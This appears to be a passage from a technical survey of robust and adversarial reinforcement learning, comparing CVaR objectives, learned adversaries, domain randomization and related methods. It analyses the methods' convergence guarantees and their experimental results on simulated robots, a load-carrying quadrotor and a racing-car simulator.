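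CVaR is hard to optimize step by step. Standard dynamic programming finds the best action in a state from the values of the states that may follow. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this method fails for CVaR. An early loss can change whether an episode belongs to the worst 1%, so the best action depends on more than the current state. Chow and colleagues fix this by adding the current risk level to the state and updating it after every step.

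Pinto and colleagues also began with CVaR as their goal, then used the adversary's maximum force in place of $\alpha$. A stronger adversary corresponds loosely to a smaller $\alpha$, but no formula converts one into the other, because CVaR needs a probability distribution over conditions and RARL doesn't define one for the forces. Suppose a push of 1.9 newtons topples a robot. An adversary limited to 2 newtons can topple it in every episode. If such pushes occur in one real episode in 100, the 2-newton limit acts like an $\alpha$ of 1%, but the same limit acts like an $\alpha$ of 0.0001% if they occur in one in a million.

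### An adversary with an explicit budget

In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network directly as the CVaR adversary. Their method, ACReL, gives the adversary a starting budget of $\eta=1/\alpha$. After the protagonist acts, the adversary observes its remaining budget and the probabilities of the possible next states, then multiplies each probability by a factor no larger than that budget. The simulator draws the next state from the changed probabilities and divides the budget by that state's factor, so the budget grows if the adversary had made the state less likely.

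Godbout and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy at the equilibrium of this game maximizes CVaR at level $1/\eta$. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium, the policy's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof requires networks that can represent the ideal players and a simulator that exposes its transition probabilities and lets the adversary change them. Most physics simulators compute a single next state, so they have no such probabilities to change. The method also works with other kinds of disturbance, but without the guarantee.

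They tested ACReL on a small grid with lava near the start. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into the lava, and −0.035 for each step. It moved at random in 10% of steps, so the shortest path, which ran along the lava, was also the riskiest. They trained with budgets of 1, 25 and 100, which correspond to $\alpha$ values of 100%, 4% and 1%, and repeated each setting ten times. As expected, policies trained with larger budgets kept farther from the lava.

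At the 4% level, ACReL came closer to the CVaR-optimal path than an established method without an adversary. At 100% and 1%, both methods were slightly too cautious. The adversary did not cause the caution at 100%, because a budget of 1 does not let it change anything. After 5 million steps, some runs of both methods had settled on poor policies, probably because they had rarely reached the goal by chance. With larger budgets, the adversary reduced random moves in safe areas to regain some budget, then used the budget when the agent came near the lava. This strategy was sensible, but the grid had only a few dozen squares and one obvious danger.

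### What a guarantee requires

Let $v$ be a policy's lowest average return over all disturbances in the set. If the real world behaves like one of those disturbances, the policy's average return there is, by definition, at least $v$. Unlike the limits on lost return for domain randomization, this guarantee can limit the failure rate. If the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is at most $-v$. With ordinary rewards the limit is looser. If episodes without a crash return at most 100 and a crash returns −1,000, a $v$ of 90 still allows crashes in about 0.9% of episodes.

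This promise is useful only if the disturbance set includes the real danger and the adversary finds the worst case, since otherwise $v$ is unknown. Training should also reach an equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium makes $v$ as high as possible and, by definition, includes a worst-case adversary, but in practice training stops before reaching one.

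The first requirement depends on the designer. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied adversaries that act through the protagonist's own actions. In one version, the adversary takes over completely with a fixed probability, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, it shifts every action a little, which resembles a steady force. For the first version, they proved that the ideal policy is the best one for the worst model in a precisely defined class. Showing that a real icy floor belongs to that class is much harder. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, note that an adversary that acts through the actions cannot reproduce some changes in the physics, such as large changes in joint mass and friction.

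Finding the worst case is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, and it can be as hard as the original one. The worst possible return is no higher than the one a trained adversary achieves, but it may be lower. A protagonist may therefore score well because its adversary is weak, not because it is robust. In the ten-push example, if each push slows the robot a little, the adversary's reward guides it toward the full sequence. If nothing changes until the robot falls, an untrained adversary that pushes at random finds the sequence only as often as domain randomization does.

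Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, make a similar criticism. Adversarial methods try a limited number of disturbances, and the worst one may lie between them. Kim and Sreenath instead let the probabilities of the next states differ from the simulator's by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The worst average then has a formula:

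$$\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the next state, the average runs over the simulator's own probabilities, and $\eta$ controls how much weight bad outcomes get. If we treat an episode of the fast policy as one step, an $\epsilon$ of about 0.036 raises its crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, which matches CVaR at 1%. With the formula, the designer doesn't have to search over forces. But the method estimates the average from sampled next states, so a crash that never appears in the sample has no effect on the result.

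### Wind from either side

An equilibrium may not exist if each player must use one fixed policy. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. The robot has to choose its gait before it feels the wind. The returns below are made up for illustration.

| Gait | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 100 | 0 |
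| Lean south | 0 | 100 |
| Walk carefully | 80 | 80 |

If the adversary always sends a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle can repeat. If training stops at any point in this cycle, the robot falls when the wind comes from the other side. It may even fall in calm weather, because it still leans to one side.

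Walking carefully guarantees the robot a return of 80, the most any fixed gait can guarantee when the wind's direction is unknown. A robot that knows the direction in advance can get 100 by leaning, so walking carefully is never the best response to a single known wind. Because 80 and 100 differ, the game has no equilibrium in fixed policies, which game theorists call pure strategies. It has one in mixed strategies, where a player chooses at random among policies. If the adversary picks each wind in half of the episodes, walking carefully is the best response, since it returns 80 and leaning averages 50. The same is true of any mixture with between 20% and 80% north wind.

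The robot has to prepare for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side, so the adversary must choose a direction at random and keep it for the whole episode. If it randomized each action separately, the wind would change direction at every step and mostly cancel out. Vinitsky and colleagues approximate this with a population of adversaries, drawing one for each episode and training all of them alongside the robot. Nothing in the objective directly rewards the adversaries for being different. Their variety comes from random starting weights and from the chance to exploit a robot that has prepared for only one kind of attack.

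Tessler and colleagues proved that when the adversary shifts every action, the protagonist's best policy may have to randomize its actions. If the adversary instead takes over with a fixed probability, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### What is proved about convergence

This second game also has one of the clearest convergence proofs. Tessler and colleagues proved that, for systems with finitely many states, each round of their algorithm multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, this guarantees that the error falls to about a tenth after 230 rounds. Each round requires solving the protagonist's problem exactly, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

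Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied linear systems with quadratic costs, where exact analysis is possible. RARL's alternating updates can fail even there. In their example, the state is a single number that should stay near zero. At every step the system multiplies it by

$$2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

where $K$ is the protagonist's only parameter and $L$ is the adversary's. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, it is 0.63, so deviations die out quickly. When the adversary trains against this frozen protagonist, $L$ keeps growing. Once it passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit. The game does have an equilibrium, at about $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, but training from this starting point never gets there.

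A better starting point does not always keep the system stable. With $K=-6.6$, the system is stable even against the worst adversary, which has $L=-2.56$. But if the protagonist then trains for long enough against that adversary, held fixed, the protagonist's own updates make the system unstable. Instability improves the protagonist's score because this game, like H-infinity control, counts the adversary's effort in the protagonist's favour, and the fixed adversary exerts more effort as the state grows.

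Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that the protagonist converges to the equilibrium under a different schedule, in which the adversary trains to its optimum after every small update of the protagonist. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. The proof requires the protagonist's first policy to keep the system stable against the worst disturbance. This is somewhat circular, since training for robustness has to begin with a policy that is already robust. For linear systems, they show how to find such a policy with tools from H-infinity control.

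Linear systems have another advantage, which is that training can come to rest only at an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show that this is not true in general. In their example, the protagonist chooses a number $\theta$ between −2 and 2 to maximize

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega,$$

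and the adversary chooses $\omega$ from the same range to minimize it. The equilibrium is at $\theta=\omega=0$. If training starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5, it instead comes to rest at a point where $\theta\omega$ equals 0.5. Starting from $\theta=0.9$ and $\omega=0.66$, for instance, it stops near $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$. The protagonist's return there is −0.25, which is the worst it can get against that adversary. Choosing $\theta=-2$ would give it 2. Training stops anyway because small changes in either direction make almost no difference.

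Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to the updates so that the two players sample from many policies instead of settling on one. They prove that in this example the noise moves the players away from the trap on average. They also argue that a network with many such directions is exponentially unlikely to start clear of every trap.

More recent theory still doesn't guarantee that two neural networks trained with RARL will reach an equilibrium. *ACREL* proves convergence for games in which the return meets a curvature condition for each player, but neural networks generally violate that condition. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that training converges to an equilibrium in a driving game, but only for an idealized version with added regularization.

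### The price of preparing for the worst

Even perfect adversarial training sacrifices some reward. The robot that walks carefully gives up 20 points in every episode where it could have known the wind. In the driving example, a full minimax adversary favours the cautious policy, which gives up 9.89 points per episode on average. It would still favour the cautious policy if the fast one crashed only once in a billion episodes, because the minimax objective doesn't weight outcomes by their probability. This is reasonable when a crash is intolerable and its probability is unknown, but wasteful when the disturbance hardly ever occurs.

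An adversary that is too strong can also prevent learning, because every policy then has the same worst-case return. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, explain that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. The adversary then gains the advantage early in training, and the protagonist may end up less robust than before.

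The simplest remedy is to limit the adversary's strength, either at a fixed level or with a limit that rises as the protagonist improves. A per-step limit still lets the adversary apply the worst allowed disturbance at every step. A budget for the whole episode, as in ACReL, is closer to real bad luck, which doesn't usually strike at every step.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, weaken the attack when the protagonist is already at risk. They found that a simulated walker facing an unrestricted adversary spent much of its training slumped or nearly motionless, learning little about walking. They changed the adversary's reward from $-r$ to $-(r+\text{risk})$, where the risk term grows as the walker gets closer to falling and so reduces the adversary's reward. This made training steadier,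 but it also gives the walker less practice at recovering. Pan and colleagues' adversary, by contrast, seeks out risky situations.

### Regret instead of return

Another remedy is to reward the adversary only for failures that the protagonist could have avoided. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, do this with a third agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same environments as the protagonist. The adversary designs an environment $\theta$ and receives the difference between their returns:

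$$\text{regret}=U^{\theta}(\pi^{A})-U^{\theta}(\pi^{P})$$

Here $U^\theta$ is the return in environment $\theta$, $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the protagonist's. If the environment is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. It gains most from environments that only the antagonist can solve.

The following table extends the driving example with a collapsed bridge, where every policy crashes. True regret is how much worse each policy does than the best policy for that environment.

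| Policy | Dry road | Icy road | Collapsed bridge | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 90 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 10 |
| Fast | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,090 |

Both policies have the same worst return, so they score equally under the minimax objective. The bridge doesn't affect regret, which is clearly lower for the cautious policy. Ranking policies by regret therefore fits the definition of a catastrophe as something a reasonable policy should avoid.

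Dennis and colleagues proved a general version under two assumptions. The first is that every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure, meaning that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread within either. The second is that a single policy can succeed wherever success is possible. Under these assumptions, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. The two-lane car from the previous section violates the second assumption, because no single policy can succeed in both of its simulators.

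In practice, regret is measured against the antagonist's return, not the best possible return. If the antagonist also crashes on ice, the measured regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for producing ice. A rare failure can therefore go undetected because neither agent has learned to avoid it.

### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

The adversary can also pay for its own force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, divide the protagonist's expected cost by the size of the disturbance:

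$$J=\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $c_{k+1}$ is the cost that follows step $k$, $w_k$ is the disturbance and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The protagonist tries to lower $J$ and the adversary tries to raise it. Doubling every force multiplies the denominator by four, so it benefits the adversary only if it more than quadruples the cost. If it raises the cost from 10 to 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5. If it topples the robot and raises the cost to 100, the ratio climbs to 25.

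For training, Lee and Lee take the logarithm, $\ln J=\ln J_1-\ln J_2$. The adversary, with parameters $\phi$, then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi \ln J=\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

Multiplying by $J_1$ gives $\nabla_\phi J_1-(J_1/J_2)\nabla_\phi J_2$, the direction Morimoto and Doya's disturber would follow if $g^2$ equaled the current value of $J_1/J_2$. The method therefore sets the penalty for effort automatically. The protagonist's updates change in size but not direction, if one ignores the protagonist's indirect effect on $J_2$, as Lee and Lee do.

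If the protagonist incurs some cost even without a disturbance, the ratio $J$ grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero, so in principle the adversary could do best by barely disturbing the system. In their implementation, Lee and Lee add 1 to the size of each denominator in the gradient, which keeps those terms finite. They also state that the method has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it evaluates the ratio for the adversary that training produces, not for the worst possible disturbance.

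## Simulation experiments with changed physics

The theorems don't establish how well either method works with neural networks. To find out, researchers usually train a policy in one version of a simulator, then test it without further training on a heavier body, a slipperier floor or an added force. Most of these experiments use a few standard robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a single hopping leg, Walker2d walks on two legs, Half-Cheetah runs on two legs and Ant has four. All four robots earn reward mainly for moving forward.

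### RARL against no adversary

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah, a three-link swimmer, and a cart that balances a pole. They chose by hand where the adversary could push, such as on Hopper's foot or on Half-Cheetah's torso and feet. For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 without an adversary, from different random starting weights.

In the unchanged simulator, both methods mastered balancing the pole, and RARL had the higher average return on the other four tasks. Its best Walker2d policy returned 5,854, against 5,418 without an adversary, and its best Half-Cheetah policy returned 5,444, against 5,093. The best policies for Hopper and the swimmer were about equal. RARL's higher averages are surprising, because preparing for the worst should lower reward somewhat in ordinary conditions. Perhaps the adversary forced the robots out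 of poor gaits they would otherwise have kept.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the friction or the mass of the robot's torso, both of which had stayed at standard values during training. When friction changed, returns dropped sharply for policies trained without an adversary and less for RARL's policies. RARL also did better at most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. Training against forces may have helped with changed friction because the adversary pushed against gravity when Hopper's foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip much as a slippery floor would.

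However, the comparison policies had trained without any disturbance. The experiment shows that RARL beat training in one fixed simulator, but the benefit might have come from disturbances in general and not from a learned adversary. Pinto and colleagues also did not test domain randomization, so the experiment does not show how RARL compares with it.

### Adversary populations against domain randomization

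In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues compared domain randomization with adversarial training on three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. They trained policies with no disturbance, with domain randomization, and with populations of one, three or five adversaries. Each adversary could change the protagonist's motor commands, which ranged from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25. They used the same number of simulated steps for every method and repeated the training ten times per robot.

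The policies were tested in two ways. The first test varied torso mass and friction over a grid. For Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal. For the other two robots, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. The randomized policies had trained on exactly these ranges, which gave them a deliberate advantage. The second test used eight conditions per robot, in which some surfaces had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. These mixtures were new even to the randomized policies, because randomization had scaled the friction of all surfaces together.

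| Average return | No disturbance | Randomized | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, new conditions | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah, grid | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-Cheetah, new conditions | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
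| Ant, new conditions | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Randomization did best on Ant, and populations of adversaries did best on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper's new conditions, randomization and training against three adversaries had similar average returns, but randomization had by far the better worst case, even though adversarial training aims to improve the worst case. The randomized policies returned between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight conditions. The policies trained against three adversaries returned more than 2,000 in five conditions but only about 600 in the other three, barely more than policies trained with no disturbance. Hopper earns a point for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls, so an average of 600 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps suggests that it often fell.

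The slippery floor alone doesn't explain these failures. All three conditions had one, but so did one of the five in which the adversarially trained policies did well. The adversaries acted only through the motors, so the three conditions may have been outside the set of disturbances the adversaries could produce.

On Hopper, the return in new conditions rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined as more were added. This may be because, with a fixed number of training steps, each additional adversary leaves less practice for the others.

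### How randomization hurt Half-Cheetah

On Half-Cheetah, randomized policies did worse than policies trained with no disturbance, even on the ranges they had trained on. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomized policies did much better at the lowest friction levels and much worse elsewhere. The researchers suspected that maximizing the average had improved performance at low friction by worsening it on the rest of the range.

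That can't be the whole explanation, because the policies trained with no disturbance averaged 5,659 over the same grid, against 3,864 for the randomized ones. The guarantees for domain randomization assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance, but here it missed better policies that existed. Vinitsky and colleagues also blamed part of the result on the difficulty of the optimization.

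The researchers then trained new policies with friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal instead of between 0.1 and 0.9. With this range, randomization became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah. The new range left out the extremely slippery floors and was centred on normal friction, which the original range had not included. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered more.

Adversarial training avoided the problem because it did not use the friction range, but somebody still had to choose a limit on the adversaries' strength. Setting a range well requires some knowledge of the robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then randomizing the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong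 behavior.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

A high return at the end of adversarial training may mean only that the adversary is weak or predictable. To check, Vinitsky and colleagues tested each protagonist against the adversaries from other training runs. All the adversaries had the same powers and differed only in the randomness of their training.

Protagonists that had trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. They had learned to counter a particular opponent, so their true worst-case return was far below their return in training. Protagonists that had trained against three adversaries did well against nearly every adversary. They also coped better with changed mass and friction, which suggests that they had become more robust and had not simply faced weaker adversaries.

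### The cost-to-disturbance ratio on two pendulums

Lee and Lee tested their ratio method in 2026 on a cart that balances either a single pole or two poles joined end to end. They compared it with training on the unchanged system, with randomized masses, with random forces, with RARL, and with two methods in which the adversary interferes with the protagonist's actions. Each method got 20 training runs of 100,000 steps. The tests applied a steady sideways force or changed the masses, and lower scores were better.

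On the single pendulum, the ratio method had no clear advantage, and the ranking depended on the test. With the worst combination of masses, randomization had the lowest cost (11.78, against 16.67 for the ratio method and 21.85 for RARL). Under the strongest force, it had the highest (53.59, against 34.14 for the ratio method and 28.48 for RARL). The randomized policies had trained with different masses but never with a sideways force, so unsurprisingly they did well only on the first test.

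The double pendulum is harder to balance, and an episode ends early with a penalty when it falls. Here the ratio method had the lowest cost at every force:

| Steady force | Cost with the ratio method | Lowest cost with another method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the ratio method's policies fell in 8% of episodes, while policies from the main comparison methods fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit of 5, the ratio method's policies fell in 78%. The ratio method also had the lowest cost at eight of nine combinations of masses, even though the randomized policies had trained on that range of masses and its own had not. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17 and the best method's was 1.65.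 Averaged over all nine combinations, its advantage over random forces was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of this advantage has little to do with robustness. The ratio method was already far ahead with no force and normal masses, so the other methods had not learned the ordinary task well in 100,000 steps. The random-force comparison also has a weakness, because Lee and Lee drew a new random force at every training step but tested the policies with a steady force. Forces that change at every step mostly cancel out, so training with a random force that stays constant for a whole episode would have been a fairer comparison. The results support a learned adversary over rapidly changing random forces, but not over randomization in general.

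### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath's method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), combines randomization with two kinds of pessimism. It uses their formula for the worst average over nearby next-state distributions, with a network that predicts the setting $\eta$ for each situation. It also trains on a collection of simulators and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly:

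$$w_k\;\propto\;\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and the weights $w_k$ must add up to 1. Here $\rho_k$ is the original probability of simulator $k$, $h_k$ is the policy's estimated value in it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights shift towards hard simulators. If three simulators are equally likely and the policy's values in them are 10, 8 and 2, a $\beta$ of 0.2 gives them weights of about 13%, 20% and 67%. A limit on how far the weights may move from the original probabilities determines $\beta$. As with CVaR, a simulator that is missing from the collection gets no weight.

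The Walker2d experiments varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, with five training runs per method. Values between 0.8 and 1.2 counted as within the training range. Within that range, RAPO scored about as well as ordinary training. Outside it, ordinary training's scores collapsed, domain randomization's declined more slowly, RARL's were unstable, and RAPO's fell only a little. Raising friction above normal had no effect on the simulated forces, so half of the friction test added no difficulty.

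Further experiments removed parts of RAPO to test which ones mattered. With both kinds of pessimism switched off, RAPO becomes ordinary domain randomization over the same simulators, and its return fell fastest outside the training range. Removing only one kind hurt less. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated algorithms because the training budget and other settings stayed the same. However, RAPO needs more computation per step.

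A second task was to fly a quadrotor with a load hanging from a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, almost twice the quadrotor's mass, on a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of random forces.

| Method | Tracking error in training conditions | Tracking error in the harder test | Crashes in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
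| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst-scoring randomized simulators | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the sample size is unclear. Even if RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

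### Risk aversion without an adversary

A policy can also learn to be cautious without an adversary or a set of randomized simulators. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected data in a single simulator and altered what the learner concluded from it. If the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, their method imagines five slightly different results:

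$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

Each component of $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, so every part of the movement may turn out up to 20% larger or smaller. The method estimates the value of each imagined result and takes a weighted average, with the largest weight on the worst result. In the main setting, the weights from worst to best are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. This kind of weighting is provably equivalent to letting an adversary change the probabilities of different physics at every step, so the method doesn't need to train a separate adversary.

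The experiments tested the method on five tasks with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, with five training runs each. Besides earning reward, each policy had to keep its total cost within a budget of 100, with a cost of 1 for every step in which it broke a safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed. The tests changed the length of the pole or torso, or the density of the torso.

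| Training method | Policies within the safety budget | Reward, relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 |
| Imagined changes, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 |
| Imagined changes, more weight on bad results | 80% | 1.08 |
| Randomization of the tested property | 76% | 1.14 |
| Randomization of a different property | 55% | 1.02 |
| Learned adversary | 82% | 1.05 |

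Imagining changes alone raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74%, and giving extra weight to bad results added another six percentage points. Domain randomization earned the most reward when it varied the property that later changed, but when it varied a different one, such as the pole's mass instead of its length, it barely improved on standard training.

The learned adversary had the highest share of safe policies, 82% against 80%, but that difference means little with only five training runs per task. It did especially well on the four-legged robot, while the risk-averse method did better on the other three tasks. The risk-averse method is more practical where an adversary would be dangerous, such as when training on a real machine.

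### Why results for a single adversary differ

Training against a single adversary helped in experiments by Pinto and colleagues and by Queeney and Benosman, but Vinitsky and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In their experiments, a single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return in new conditions but lowered it slightly on the grid, and it made almost no difference on Half-Cheetah.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that their results differed from RARL's because RARL used hand-picked forces. A push on the foot directly affects the robot's contact with the floor, whereas an adversary that adds to the motor commands can act only through the joints.

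In a controlled comparison, the type and strength of the adversary both mattered. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained policies on five simulated robots with adversaries that slightly shifted the next state. Adversaries that followed a simple linear rule gave more consistent improvements than random noise or shifts calculated from the policy's own value estimates. With one strength limit for all robots, the linear adversaries made Hopper, Walker2d and Ant more robust to changed mass and friction but did not help Half-Cheetah or Humanoid. Stanton and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of finding one limit that suits every robot. They used two adversaries and did not test domain randomization.

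The way the adversary intervenes may also matter. Queeney and Benosman's adversary took full control in 5% of steps, while Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries shifted every action, and that second game may require a randomized policy. This difference can't explain everything, because Lee and Lee tried both types on the single pendulum and both made ordinary performance much worse. Takeovers raised the cost from 0.61 to 4.24, and shifts raised it to 8.17.

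Chance also affects the results. The adversary swaps showed that training against one opponent can prepare a policy for only one kind of attack, so the policy will do well if the changed physics happens to resemble that attack. Hopper's returns after training against one adversary varied widely between runs in the conditions where it did best, with standard deviations of 540 to 620 around averages near 1,200.

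The experiments also used different learning algorithms and schedules for updating the two agents, so it is hard to isolate any one cause. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing robust methods, removes the first difference by implementing RARL, domain randomization and Queeney and Benosman's method with the same learning algorithm.

### Failures too rare for these tests

Experiments of this kind can measure average return under moderate changes that last for a whole episode, but they include too few episodes to measure the rate of rare catastrophes. Vinitsky and colleagues ran about 200 episodes per method in each condition, 20 for each of ten policies. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, there is an 82% chance that 200 episodes contain no failure. If a single failure occurs and reduces that episode's return from 2,000 to zero, the average falls by only 10 points, which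 is negligible next to the variation between training runs.

Counting falls directly helps, but the sample can still be too small to reveal rare ones. Lee and Lee ran 1,000 episodes of at most four seconds at each force, and the ratio method's double pendulum never fell at forces of up to 2. Even if those episodes were independent, having no falls would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 0.3%, or about one fall every 22 minutes.

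The number of training runs matters too. If one run in 20 produces a dangerous policy, an experiment with five runs has a 77% chance of never producing one, no matter how many episodes it uses to test each policy.

A safety budget can also hide failures. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, a policy counted as safe if it broke the safety rule in an average of at most 100 steps per 1,000-step episode. That makes sense for a limit on joint speed, but it would be far too lenient if each violation were a crash.

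## Simulation experiments that count crashes

Driving simulators record every collision, so experiments in them can test the claim about rare catastrophes more directly than experiments that measure the average returns of walking robots. Pan and colleagues based their claim on one such experiment in 2019. Other researchers have tried adversaries that attack at less than full strength, falsify what the car observes, or drive other cars. Some have replaced the adversary with many ordinary drivers.

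### A cautious driver and an adversary drawn to risk

Pan and colleagues trained a car to drive around the Michigan Speedway, a track in the racing simulator TORCS. The car received camera images and chose among nine actions, which combined steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, braking or neither. While it was neither stuck nor damaged, its reward at each step was

$$r=0.025\,v\left(\cos\alpha-|\sin\alpha|-\frac{2p}{w}\right)$$

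where $v$ is its speed, $\alpha$ the angle between its motion and the road, $p$ its distance from the centre line and $w$ the width of the road. If it was stuck or damaged, it received a *catastrophe reward* of −2.5 instead, which is much larger than the reward for a step of good driving.

The car learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the discounted total of future rewards for each available action. Here the network had ten output branches, each trained on a different random sample of the car's experience, so it made ten predictions per action. Pan and colleagues took the variance of these predictions as a measure of risk. The protagonist subtracted it when comparing actions, and the adversary, which had ten predictions of its own, added it:

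$$\hat Q_P=Q_P-0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_P),\qquad \hat Q_A=Q_A+0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)$$

Here $Q_P$ is the protagonist's predicted return for an action, and $Q_A$ is the adversary's, which counts the same rewards with the opposite sign. If five of the protagonist's branches predict 0 for an action and the other five predict −2.5, the average is −1.25, the variance is about 1.56, and the adjusted value is about −1.41. The adjustment is modest, but it can change which of two actions with similar averages is chosen.

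The adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten steps by the protagonist, choosing from the same nine actions. It did not push the car or change its physics. It joined training only after 550,000 steps, because a protagonist that faced an adversary from the start never earned any reward.

### Separating the adversary from the risk term

Pan and colleagues compared six training methods. They tested each one in normal driving, with a random action after every ten steps, and with a trained adversary acting equally often. The table gives the average best catastrophe reward per episode, where values closer to zero are better.

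| Training method | Normal test | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction per action, no disturbance | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten predictions, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten predictions, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten predictions, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten predictions, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten predictions, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

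In the adversarial test, most of the improvement came from training against an adversary instead of random actions. This improved the score by 1.1 without the risk term and by 1.9 with it. Adding the risk term improved the score by 0.9 when training used an adversary, but by only 0.1 when it used random actions.

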